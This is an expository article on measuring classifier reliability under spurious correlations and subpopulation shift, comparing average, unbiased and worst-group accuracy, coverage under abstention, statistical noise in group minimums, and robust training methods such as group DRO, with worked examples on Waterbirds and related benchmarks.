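# Worst-group accuracy, average accuracy and robust coverage as measures of model reliability

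## The measures and what each one counts

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Its accuracy is the share of test cases it gets right. A model can have high accuracy and still do badly on a rare kind of case, because rare cases have little effect on the total. Average accuracy, unbiased accuracy and worst-group accuracy combine the same test results in different ways, and differ mainly in how much weight they give rare cases. Other measures, including coverage and robust coverage, apply to models that may decline to answer.

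### Birds, backgrounds and groups

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird (any other bird). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against a forest. A model that used only the background would therefore label 95% of the training images correctly.

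A group is a named part of the data, usually one combination of the true label and some other attribute. Here, two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups of very unequal size. The last column of the table gives an imaginary model's accuracies, for use in the calculations below.

| Group | Training images | Share of training data | Accuracy of an imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|
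| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,057 | 22.0% | 95% |
| Landbirds on water | about 184 | 3.8% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 50% |

(The two approximate counts follow from the total of 4,795 images and the 95/5 split.)

The link between background and bird is a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the model. In statistics the phrase usually means correlation without causation, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) start from that sense in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. In their formal definition, the attribute is "non-predictive" of the label, even though the background gives the right answer 95 times in 100. Here "non-predictive" means that the background has no bearing on what the bird is, so its predictive value can vanish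 when the pictures come from somewhere else.

A subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of the groups between training and use. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the training data and the data met later as mixtures of the same groups with different weights. For example, pictures of waterbirds on land may become more or less common, but they look the same as before. Yang and colleagues count spurious correlation as one of four basic kinds of subpopulation shift. In the other three, some attribute values are rare in the training data, some labels are rare, or some attribute values are missing.

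Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) would not include that last kind. In *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, they use "subpopulation shift" only when training has covered every group that appears later. They classify unseen groups, such as patients from a new hospital, as domain generalization. They acknowledge that the border is blurry, since a group might be present in training but very rare.

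### Three ways to combine the same results

Suppose the data have *m* groups. Write $a_g$ for the model's accuracy on group $g$ and $p_g$ for that group's share of the data. Then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g} p_g\, a_g$$

$$\text{unbiased accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g} a_g$$

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\, a_g$$

The imaginary model has an average accuracy of 96.8% when the groups are weighted by their training shares. Its unbiased accuracy is 81% and its worst-group accuracy is 50%. The worst group is waterbirds on land, where the model does no better than chance. These images make up so little of the data that classifying all of them correctly would raise the average by only about half a percentage point.

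Average accuracy estimates how often the model will be right if future cases have the same mix as the data used to weight the average. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, has a similar aim. It fits a model to minimise its average error on the training data, so a group with 1.2% of the images has about 1.2% of the weight in that average.

Unbiased accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies, so every group counts equally. Seo, Lee and Han (2021) compute it this way in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* and report it beside worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues use the name "adjusted accuracy" for an equivalent measure, accuracy on a dataset with groups of equal size. The name "unbiased" is slightly misleading, since the equal mix may not resemble any population the model will be used on.

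Class-balanced accuracy, despite its similar name, averages accuracy over the labels and ignores the attribute. On data with the same mix of groups as the training set, the imaginary model is right on 98.1% of landbirds and 92.7% of waterbirds. Its class-balanced accuracy is therefore 95.4%, which again hides the trouble with waterbirds on land.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest average accuracy that any change in group proportions could produce, provided accuracy within each group stays the same. The new average is a weighted mean of the group accuracies, and a weighted mean cannot fall below its smallest term. The average would equal the worst-group accuracy only if every case came from the worst group.

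Worst-group accuracy is a floor only if the makeup of each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes a version of Waterbirds that changes which species make up the minority group. That group's accuracy can then change, so the old minimum is no longer a guaranteed floor.

Yang and colleagues point out another limit of worst-group accuracy, which is that it measures a form of recall and leaves out precision. Because the true label is part of a group's definition, accuracy on the group "waterbirds on land" is the share of those birds that the model labels as waterbirds. Precision is the share of the model's "waterbird" predictions that are correct. In a medical test, missing a disease and falsely reporting one may have quite different consequences, and a single minimum over groups doesn't separate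 the two errors.

### Which average?

Researchers use the word "average" for at least three different quantities, and the imaginary model shows how far apart these can lie.

Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water in the Waterbirds test set, unlike in the training set, so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure. Plain accuracy on this test set would therefore give misplaced birds much more weight than their share of the training data. To correct for this, they compute each group's accuracy and then average the results, weighting each group by its share of the training data. For the imaginary model, this gives the 96.8% above.

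*Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (2024) instead defines "Average Accuracy" as accuracy over the whole test set, which usually has as many cases that fit the spurious correlation as cases that break it. If landbirds make up 77% of the test images, as they do in training, the imaginary model scores 85.6% on this measure. In *BiasEdit* (2026), which presents a method for editing biased training images, "Avg" means a group average. The imaginary model's unweighted mean accuracy over the four bird groups is 81%.

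So the same model can have an "average" of 96.8%, 85.6% or 81%. A reader comparing two published tables could easily mistake a difference that large for progress in training methods.

Accuracy on "bias-conflicting" samples, those where the spurious feature points to the wrong answer, can lead to the same mistake. *Learning from Failure* (2020) reports this measure, and later work has continued to do so. In Waterbirds, these samples are the landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land. The imaginary model scores 73% when the two groups are pooled over the same test set, because the easier landbirds outnumber the waterbirds, but its accuracy on the worst group is still 50%.

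### The groups behind the minimum

Worst-group accuracy needs no weights, so it avoids the confusion over averages, but it depends on how the groups are defined. Splitting a group in two can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it, because the accuracy of the whole group lies between the accuracies of its parts. A model with a high worst-group score may still do badly on examples spread across the listed groups.

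Small groups also give imprecise estimates. If a group has ten test cases, one more mistake lowers its accuracy by ten percentage points. Seo and colleagues exclude any task whose smallest test group has fewer than ten examples. Sagawa and colleagues re-split a language dataset so that its test set would include more of the rare cases.

Four datasets besides Waterbirds recur in this literature:

- CelebA contains celebrity photographs. The model predicts whether the hair is blond, the spurious attribute is gender, and blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
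- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences. The model decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never", which goes with contradiction.
- CivilComments contains online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not, with mentions of a demographic identity as the spurious attribute.
- CheXpert contains chest X-rays from Stanford, from which a model predicts disease.

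The same dataset name can cover different groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) divides CivilComments into four groups by toxicity and by whether the comment mentions a Christian identity. Koh and colleagues use eight identities, which overlap because one comment can mention several. They take the lowest true positive or true negative rate across the eight.

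The papers differ more on CheXpert. Jones and colleagues predict pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, and group patients by whether they have a support device such as a chest drain. Doctors use drains to treat the condition, so patients with fluid but no device may not have been diagnosed yet. To strengthen the correlation, they also subsampled the training set until the device label matched the diagnosis in 90% of examples. Yang and colleagues predict whether an X-ray shows no illness at all, and group patients by race and gender. Their worst-group accuracy is therefore about demographic disparity, whereas Jones and colleagues' is about missed diagnoses.

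These benchmarks are old for the field but still used. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses Waterbirds and CelebA, with worst-group accuracy as its main measure. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) applies the measure to models that connect images with text and classify without task-specific training. It adds UrbanCars, a harder set of composite pictures in which both the background and a nearby object (a traffic light, a cow) correlate with the type of car.

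### When the model may decline to answer

All the measures so far assume that the model answers every case. In selective prediction, the model may abstain and leave a case to a person or some other process. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) formally defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that produces an answer and one that decides whether to give that answer or reply "don't know".

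The second function usually rests on a confidence score. Many neural networks end in a step called softmax, which turns the raw outputs into a probability for each category, and the simplest score comes from the probability of the category the model picks. For a choice between two categories, Jones and colleagues convert that probability $\hat{p}$ into the confidence

$$\hat{c} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}$$

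which is zero when the model is at 50/50 and grows without limit as $\hat{p}$ approaches 1. The conversion makes the scores easier to plot and doesn't change which cases the model gives up first, since only their order matters. An alternative called Monte Carlo dropout runs the model several times with random parts switched off, and treats answers that vary little as confident ones.

Given a threshold $\tau$, the model answers when $\hat{c} \geq \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. For example, a hypothetical model gets 900 of 1,000 X-rays right. If a threshold makes it abstain on 200, it might get 760 of the remaining 800 right. Its coverage is then 80% and its selective accuracy is 95%, compared with 90% on all 1,000.

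Coverage and selective accuracy can also be calculated for each group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients belong to a rare group, and the model answers 20 of their cases and gets 8 right. Coverage and selective accuracy for that group are both 40%, at the same threshold that gave good results overall. The definition of the threshold does not require either measure to be similar across groups.

Raising $\tau$ from zero, where the model answers everything, traces the accuracy–coverage curve, which plots selective accuracy against coverage. Jones and colleagues plot each group's selective accuracy against average coverage, so a single point on the horizontal axis can correspond to very different abstention rates in different groups. They choose the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers everything, and follow that group throughout, even if another group's accuracy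 falls below it at lower coverage. The curves become erratic at low coverage because few answered cases remain.

"Coverage" has a separate meaning in conformal prediction, where a model gives a set of candidate answers. Prediction-set coverage is how often that set contains the true answer.

Robust coverage is the largest share of cases a model can answer while meeting a required accuracy in every group, or under every shift considered. The invented X-ray model reaches 95% accuracy overall by answering 80% of cases, but it would need a different threshold, and would probably answer far fewer cases, to reach 95% in the rare group as well.

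## Mathematical analysis: why the average and the worst group separate

### How little the rare group weighs

Take a second imaginary model for Waterbirds. It is right on 99% of landbirds on land, 95% of waterbirds on water, 75% of landbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024), which presents a training method that needs no group labels, confirms the training counts given earlier. Weighted by the training shares, the model's average accuracy is

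$$0.7295 \times 99 + 0.2204 \times 95 + 0.0384 \times 75 + 0.0117 \times 60 \approx 96.7\%$$

Its unbiased accuracy is 82.3% and its worst-group accuracy is 60%.

The first hypothetical model had an average accuracy of 96.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 50%. Anyone choosing by average accuracy would pick it by a small margin, because it does better on landbirds on water, which are more than three times as common as waterbirds on land.

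Raising the second model's accuracy on waterbirds on land from 60% to 90% would add only 0.35 points to its average accuracy, the same gain as raising its accuracy on landbirds on land from 99% to about 99.5%.

Real models show similar gaps. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI.

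### What a high average guarantees

A high average does put some limit on how bad the worst group can be. Write $e_g = 1 - a_g$ for the error in group $g$, $E$ for the average error, and $w$ for the worst group. No term in the average can be negative, so dropping every group except the worst cannot raise the total:

$$E = \sum_g p_g e_g \;\geq\; p_w e_w \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_w \leq \frac{E}{p_w} \leq \frac{E}{p_{\min}}$$

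Average error is at least the worst group's error multiplied by that group's share of the data. This share is at least as large as the smallest group's share, so worst-group error is at most the average error divided by the smallest group's share.

For Waterbirds, dividing the average error by the smallest group's share multiplies it by about 86. Sagawa and colleagues report an average error of 2.7%, so the upper limit on worst-group error is 231%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. A model would need an average accuracy of about 99.9% to guarantee 90% accuracy in every group from the average alone, compared with 97.5% if the four groups were equal in size.

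Tightening the limit requires knowing more about the model, because a model that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right would reach it exactly. Its average accuracy would be 98.8%, higher than that of either imaginary model.

Worst-group accuracy is a firmer guarantee because average accuracy cannot fall below it, however the group proportions change. Sagawa and colleagues use this fact in group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to handle every mix of groups by minimising the loss of whichever group is doing worst.

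Average accuracy falls less when the group mix changes less drastically. If waterbirds on land grew from 1.2% to 10% of cases and the other groups shrank in proportion, the second model's average would fall to 93.5%. At 50% of cases, it would be 78.6%. Someone with a decent forecast of the future mix can therefore estimate average accuracy better than by assuming it will equal worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is most useful when no such forecast exists, or when failing one group is unacceptable however rare its members are.

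### When the shortcut helps the average

This arithmetic shows how average accuracy can be high even when worst-group accuracy is much lower, but not why training produces models with such gaps. One cause is that the shortcut helps predict the label, so ignoring it lowers average accuracy.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* includes a small mathematical example of this conflict. Each input has a core measurement, which depends on the label, and a spurious measurement, which depends on the attribute. Both have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The attribute agrees with the label in an easy subgroup and disagrees with it in a hard subgroup.

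Suppose the core and shortcut measurements are each centred on +1 or −1. A linear classifier that weights them equally is right on 92.1% of easy cases, but only 50% of cases in the hard subgroup, where the two signals cancel out. A classifier that uses only the core measurement scores 84.1% in both subgroups. If 95% of cases are easy, the equal-weight classifier has an average accuracy of 90.0%, about six points higher than the core-only classifier, but its worst-group accuracy is 34 points lower.

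Better training can't remove this conflict, because the core measurement is too noisy to give more than 84.1% accuracy by itself. A separate classifier for each subgroup could reach 92.1% in both, but only if each case's subgroup were known. The paper derives a lower bound on the gap between one shared classifier and these separate classifiers, and this bound grows with the strength of the spurious correlation.

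In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) credit earlier work with this explanation. Their own, more surprising result is that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the core features completely determine the answer.

Khani and Liang's simplest example has two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. There is one training example, with $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many choices of weights fit this example perfectly. They assume that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does in some settings.

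- Without $s$, the model learns $\hat{y} = 2z_1$ and ignores $z_2$, which it has never seen vary.
- With $s$, it spreads the weight and learns $\hat{y} = z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$.

The true weight on $z_2$ is 2. If $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 4, the model with the spurious feature comes closer to this weight, so removing the feature makes predictions worse. Otherwise, removing it helps or makes no difference. With more features, removing the spurious one can help groups that vary in one direction and hurt groups that vary in another. Khani and Liang also prove that balancing the data, so that the spurious feature and the target are independent, does not determine whether removing the feature helps or hurts.

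They then tested neural networks on a different CelebA task from the one described earlier. The network predicts whether a person wears lipstick, and the spurious feature is whether the person wears earrings. They used only 1,000 labelled photographs and repeated the experiment 50 times.

| Group | Share | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
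| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Average | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the feature lowered average accuracy by one point and raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points. Accuracy for people wearing both fell by 11 points, a loss that can't be seen from average and worst-group accuracy alone.

Much of the loss in average accuracy from removing the earrings feature was avoidable. Khani and Liang used the model with the feature to label 50,000 more photographs, then added these to the training data for a model without it. That model had an average accuracy of 83.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 58.7%. In a separate experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. Both results suggest that scarce data caused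 much of the loss.

Extra unlabelled data helped much less on a dataset of toxic comments, where the spurious features were identity terms such as "gay". Khani and Liang found that some comments are toxic when written about one identity but not another, and that some of the human labels were biased. They conclude that part of the loss on this dataset is inherent.

Removing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a model that had used both hair colour and earrings to predict whether someone was wearing lipstick. Its accuracy on people wearing earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

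### When training misses a better model

In other cases, a model that is accurate on every group exists, but training doesn't find it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a simple example in which each input is a string of +1s and −1s. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, so it is +1 exactly when the first two entries differ. The third entry matches the label except in a small share $\lambda$ of cases, and the remaining entries are noise.

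A classifier that combines the first two entries correctly is never wrong. A classifier that copies the third entry has an average accuracy of $1-\lambda$, or 95% if $\lambda$ is 5%, but a worst-group accuracy of zero. The paper proves that stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, prioritises the third entry, probably because that entry predicts the label by itself, while the first two are useful only in combination.

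Sagawa and colleagues found a related problem on Waterbirds. Their network classified essentially all of its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, yet scored 60.0% on new images from that group. It had fitted the rare examples but generalized poorly to others like them. The gap was not visible in the training results, where average and worst-group accuracy were both 100%.

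Waterbirds seems to belong mostly to this second kind of case. Sagawa and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation to get the same type of network above 90% accuracy on its worst group, with some loss of average accuracy. The pictures must therefore contain enough information about the birds to allow a much smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy.

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, connect the gap to what happens inside the network. The last layer of a network classifies a list of numbers, called a representation, that the earlier layers compute from the image. If waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water have very different representations, the last layer can easily treat them differently. For the groups that share a label $y$, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

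$$L_{\text{worst}}(y) - L_{\text{avg}}(y) \;\leq\; B\,C_1 A(y) + \max_g\, C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(m_y/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the penalty for wrong or unconfident answers. $A(y)$ is the largest average distance between the representations of two groups with label $y$, $m_y$ is the number of groups with that label, and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The constant $B$ limits the weights of the last layer, $C_1$ limits how quickly the loss can change, and $C_2$ is the largest possible loss.

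The first term is smaller when the groups have more similar representations, which tightens the bound on the gap. The second term accounts for sampling error and is large for rare groups. For the 56 waterbirds on land, with $\delta$ at 5%, it is 0.73 times the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore gives only a loose bound on the gap for Waterbirds, even if a network's representations match perfectly across groups. Some experimental evidence supports the first term. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the link between colour and digit in a dataset of coloured digits, the distance between representations grew and worst-group accuracy fell.

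### Core and spurious features in competition

In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for worst-group error. They model the representations in each of four groups as normally distributed, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all four. Changing the label shifts the mean by $\Delta_{\text{core}}$, and changing the background shifts it by $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$.

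Suppose that almost all the training data come from the two majority groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Their centres differ in both bird and background, by $\Delta_{\text{core}} + \Delta_{\text{spur}}$. Standard training then produces a linear classifier with weights $\beta$ proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\Delta_{\text{core}} + \Delta_{\text{spur}})$. Bird and background change together between these groups, so training cannot separate how much of the difference comes from the bird.

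Let $c$ and $s$ be the distances that the core and spurious shifts cover along the classifier's direction, measured in standard deviations:

$$c = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{core}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}}, \qquad s = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}}$$

The decision threshold lies halfway between the two majority clouds. For a waterbird on water, the bird and the background both push the representation to the correct side. For a waterbird on land, the background pushes it back. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, the errors are

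$$\text{majority: } \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(c+s)\right) \qquad\qquad \text{minority: } \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(s-c)\right)$$

In the table, $c$ stays at 4 while the spurious term grows. The last column assumes that minority groups make up 5% of the cases the model is used on.

| Spurious term $s$ | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% |
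| 4 | under 0.01% | 50.0% | 2.5% |
| 6 | under 0.01% | 84.1% | 4.2% |

Between the first row and the second, average error falls by more than half while minority error rises sevenfold. A developer watching only the average would see an improvement. When the two terms are equal, the minority groups do no better than chance, which is what happened in the hard subgroup of the two-measurement example. Beyond that point the model is wrong about them more often than right. (The distance of a case from the threshold is its margin, and it matters again when a model may abstain.)

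Park and colleagues' assumptions are strong. They justify the shared covariance by citing evidence that it roughly holds for representations in deep networks, and they treat the near-absence of minority groups as an extreme case that makes the mathematics manageable. The formula also describes a classifier fitted to unlimited data, so it does not cover the failure Sagawa and colleagues saw, in which a network fits a few rare images but does not generalise from them. In Park and colleagues' experiments, worst-group accuracy fell as the spurious term grew and rose as the core term grew, which supports the direction of the formula more than its exact values.

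### Noise in the minimum

So far the accuracy in each group has been a known number. In practice people estimate it from a limited test set, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If $\hat{a}_g$ is an unbiased estimate of $a_g$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_g \hat{a}_g\Big] \;\leq\; \min_g \mathbb{E}[\hat{a}_g] = \min_g a_g$$

because taking the minimum favours whichever group had bad luck. Imagine a model that is equally good everywhere, with a true accuracy of 90% in each of four groups, tested on 50 cases per group. Its measured worst-group accuracy will be about 85.5% on average. With 20 such groups it will be about 81.5%. The model is the same in both tests, so worst-group scores from datasets with different numbers of groups are not directly comparable.

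Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found a similar problem in measures of the differences between groups, such as the highest accuracy minus the lowest. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. Every measure they tried exaggerated the true differences, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups.

Lum and colleagues derived the exact excess for one measure, the variance of accuracy between groups. It equals the average sampling variance of the group estimates, so an analyst can subtract it. Uncertainty intervals are harder to correct because the usual bootstrap resamples observed data that already contain noise, and so adds noise a second time. They tested the bootstrap on 100 groups with identical true accuracy. Across 1,000 simulations, the nominal 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even after the subtraction.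 With a second correction for the resampling, the intervals contained zero 99.7% of the time.

Lum and colleagues' correction can change a conclusion. On a dataset of census records, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences between racial groups and between age groups in how often a model recognised high earners, but the corrected intervals included zero. The correction applies to the variance, and there is no equally simple formula for the bias of a minimum.

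Even a single group's accuracy can be quite uncertain. A common choice here is the Wilson interval. For an observed accuracy $\hat{a}$ on $n$ cases, it is

$$\frac{\hat{a} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods for small evaluations and finds that this interval and a similar one, the Jeffreys interval, do best on simulated right-or-wrong data.

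The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land. It would have had about 68 if it had kept the training proportions. *SwordBench* (2026) lists 133 in the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. The table shows the intervals for a model that classifies about 60% of these birds correctly.

| Waterbirds on land tested | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 642 (test set) | 385 | 56.1% to 63.7% |
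| 133 (validation set) | 80 | 51.7% to 68.1% |
| 68 (at training proportions) | 41 | 48.4% to 71.1% |

A sample of 68 images is too small to confidently distinguish a model with 50% accuracy from one with 70%. These intervals also leave out differences between training runs. For standard training on Waterbirds, Park and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%, plus or minus 4.7 points, compared with Sagawa and colleagues' 60.0%.

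### Subpopulations nobody named

Noise also limits how finely anyone can divide the data. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, many of them nearly empty. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for this kind of analysis, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes are combined. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup, whether chosen in advance or discovered in the data, with all other patients. Because so many comparisons would produce false alarms, it applies a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows.

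A minimum group size keeps the estimates stable, but it can leave the people most at risk out of the analysis. The result still depends on someone having listed the right attributes.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) proposes an alternative that does not require listing the subpopulations. The analyst chooses a set of attributes $Z$ and a minimum share $\alpha$, then measures the model's highest expected loss over all subpopulations that make up at least that share of the data. Formally, these are the distributions $Q_Z$ for which the data distribution $P_Z$ can be written as a mixture $aQ_Z + (1-a)Q'_Z$ with $a \geq \alpha$.

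The answer to this search is the average over the worst $\alpha$ share of cases, sorted by expected loss given their attributes. In finance, the same quantity is called conditional value-at-risk and is used to describe the worst outcomes of an investment.

For the second imaginary model, let $Z$ be the combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst 1% of cases is 60%, which equals the worst-group accuracy. The worst 5% consists of all the waterbirds on land, where accuracy is 60%, and nearly all the landbirds on water, where it is 75%, so accuracy on the worst 5% is 71.5%. Accuracy rises to 89.1% for the worst 20% and to the average of 96.7% for the whole population.

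An analyst can also work backwards from a required accuracy. This model is at least 80% accurate on every such subpopulation that makes up about 7.8% or more of the data. Li and colleagues call this threshold size a certificate of robustness, and a smaller threshold is better.

The choice of $Z$ still matters a great deal. For the same model and the worst 5%:

| Attributes that may define a subpopulation | Lowest accuracy |
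|---|---|
| Bird only | 93.2% |
| Background only | 92.0% |
| Bird and background | 71.5% |
| Anything at all | 34.8% |

Neither attribute alone reveals the problem. In the last row, a subpopulation can contain all the model's mistakes, so its error is the average error divided by its share of the data, 5%. This is the bound from the start of the section, and it is the strongest guarantee that follows from the average when nobody knows how the errors cluster. Li and colleagues' method removes the need to list groups, but someone still has to decide which attributes to include.

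Measurement also gets harder when $Z$ includes something like age or income. Few cases share exactly the same values, so nobody can directly observe the expected loss at each value. Li and colleagues train a second model to predict this loss from $Z$, use separate data to average the loss over the worst part, and correct for the second model's errors. Their bounds on the remaining error grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so very small subpopulations are still difficult to assess.

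The method was applied to data from 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely. Four types of model predicted the dose about equally well, both on average and on the worst subpopulations, which supports using the simplest, linear regression. But for all four models, prediction loss on the worst 5% was as much as six times the average.

In another test, the method did distinguish between four image classifiers that each identified land use in satellite photographs with about 60% accuracy. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but a model based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, did best in the worst-case analysis. The CLIP model scored 56% on photographs from later years, against 51% to 53% for the others, and 38% on photographs from Africa, against 31% to 33%.

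That is encouraging, although it comes from one dataset and four models. The method accounts for new mixtures of the cases already in the data, but photographs from later years may also show things that the earlier ones didn't. Even the CLIP model did much worse in Africa than you would expect from its original 61%.

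## Training experiments: what raising worst-group accuracy costs

Standard training gives rare groups very little weight, so an obvious remedy is to give them more. Researchers developed several ways to do this between 2019 and 2022, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still use them as the standard baselines for new methods.

### The older methods, step by step

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each training example by a fixed weight, which is larger for rare groups. To make the four Waterbirds groups count equally, each waterbird on land needs about 62 times the weight of each landbird on land. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images on Waterbirds.

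Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the weights during training. Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe the steps that it repeats:

1. Estimate the current loss in each group.
2. Shift weight towards the groups with higher losses.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted sum of the losses.

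If $R_g$ is the loss in group $g$ and $q_g$ is that group's weight, the usual update in the second step is

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta R_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta R_h}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With $\eta$ at 0.1, one step raises the worse group's weight from 50% to 52.5%. Ten steps raise it to 73% if the losses stay the same.

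Shifting weight between groups isn't enough by itself, because once the network has memorised the rare birds, no group has much training loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong regularisation, which penalises large parameters in the network, and stopped training early. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the group's size. This term is about eight times larger for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land, so it shifts more weight to the group on which the network is likely to generalise worst.

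Just Train Twice (2021) doesn't need group labels for the training images. It trains a first model briefly, then trains a second model with extra weight on the images the first one misclassified. The first model's training has to stop early because a fully trained model might make no errors on the training data.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* includes a formula that helps explain when such errors identify the right cases. Suppose the background matches the bird in a share $\rho$ of images, and the first model's answer follows the background in a share $1-\epsilon$ of them, whether or not the background matches. The share of its errors that come from misplaced birds is then

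$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

If 95% of birds appear on their usual background ($\rho$) and the first model departs from the background 2% of the time ($\epsilon$), misplaced birds make up 72% of its errors but only 5% of the data. If the model followed the background only 80% of the time, they would make up 17% of its errors. Training twice therefore works best when the first model relies almost entirely on the shortcut.

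Deep feature reweighting (2022) starts from an ordinarily trained network, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. The idea is that the earlier layers have already learned to represent the bird, and the last layer only gives too much weight to the background. Refitting is quick because the last layer is small, and it works best on images held back from the original training.

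### Where average accuracy fell and where it did not

Three recent papers report both average and worst-group accuracy, with spreads. Jeong and colleagues compare group DRO with their extension of it, MEDRO, which gives each group its own last layer, trains these layers with emphasis on the worst pairing of layer and group, and averages their outputs at test time. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, generate extra images that resemble the rarer clusters in the training data, then refit the last layer on a balanced set of synthetic images. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, train two classifiers to disagree with each other, as explained later in this section.

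MetaShift, the third dataset in the table, contains photographs of cats and dogs. In the training set, the cats appear with sofas and beds, and the dogs with benches and bikes.

| Dataset | Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard training | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 23.5 ± 3.8 | Jeong and colleagues |
| | Group DRO | 96.1 ± 1.3 | 84.1 ± 2.4 | Jeong and colleagues |
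| | MEDRO | 94.2 ± 1.8 | 86.3 ± 1.9 | Jeong and colleagues |
| | Standard training | 90.8 ± 0.5 | 73.2 ± 4.2 | Luo and colleagues |
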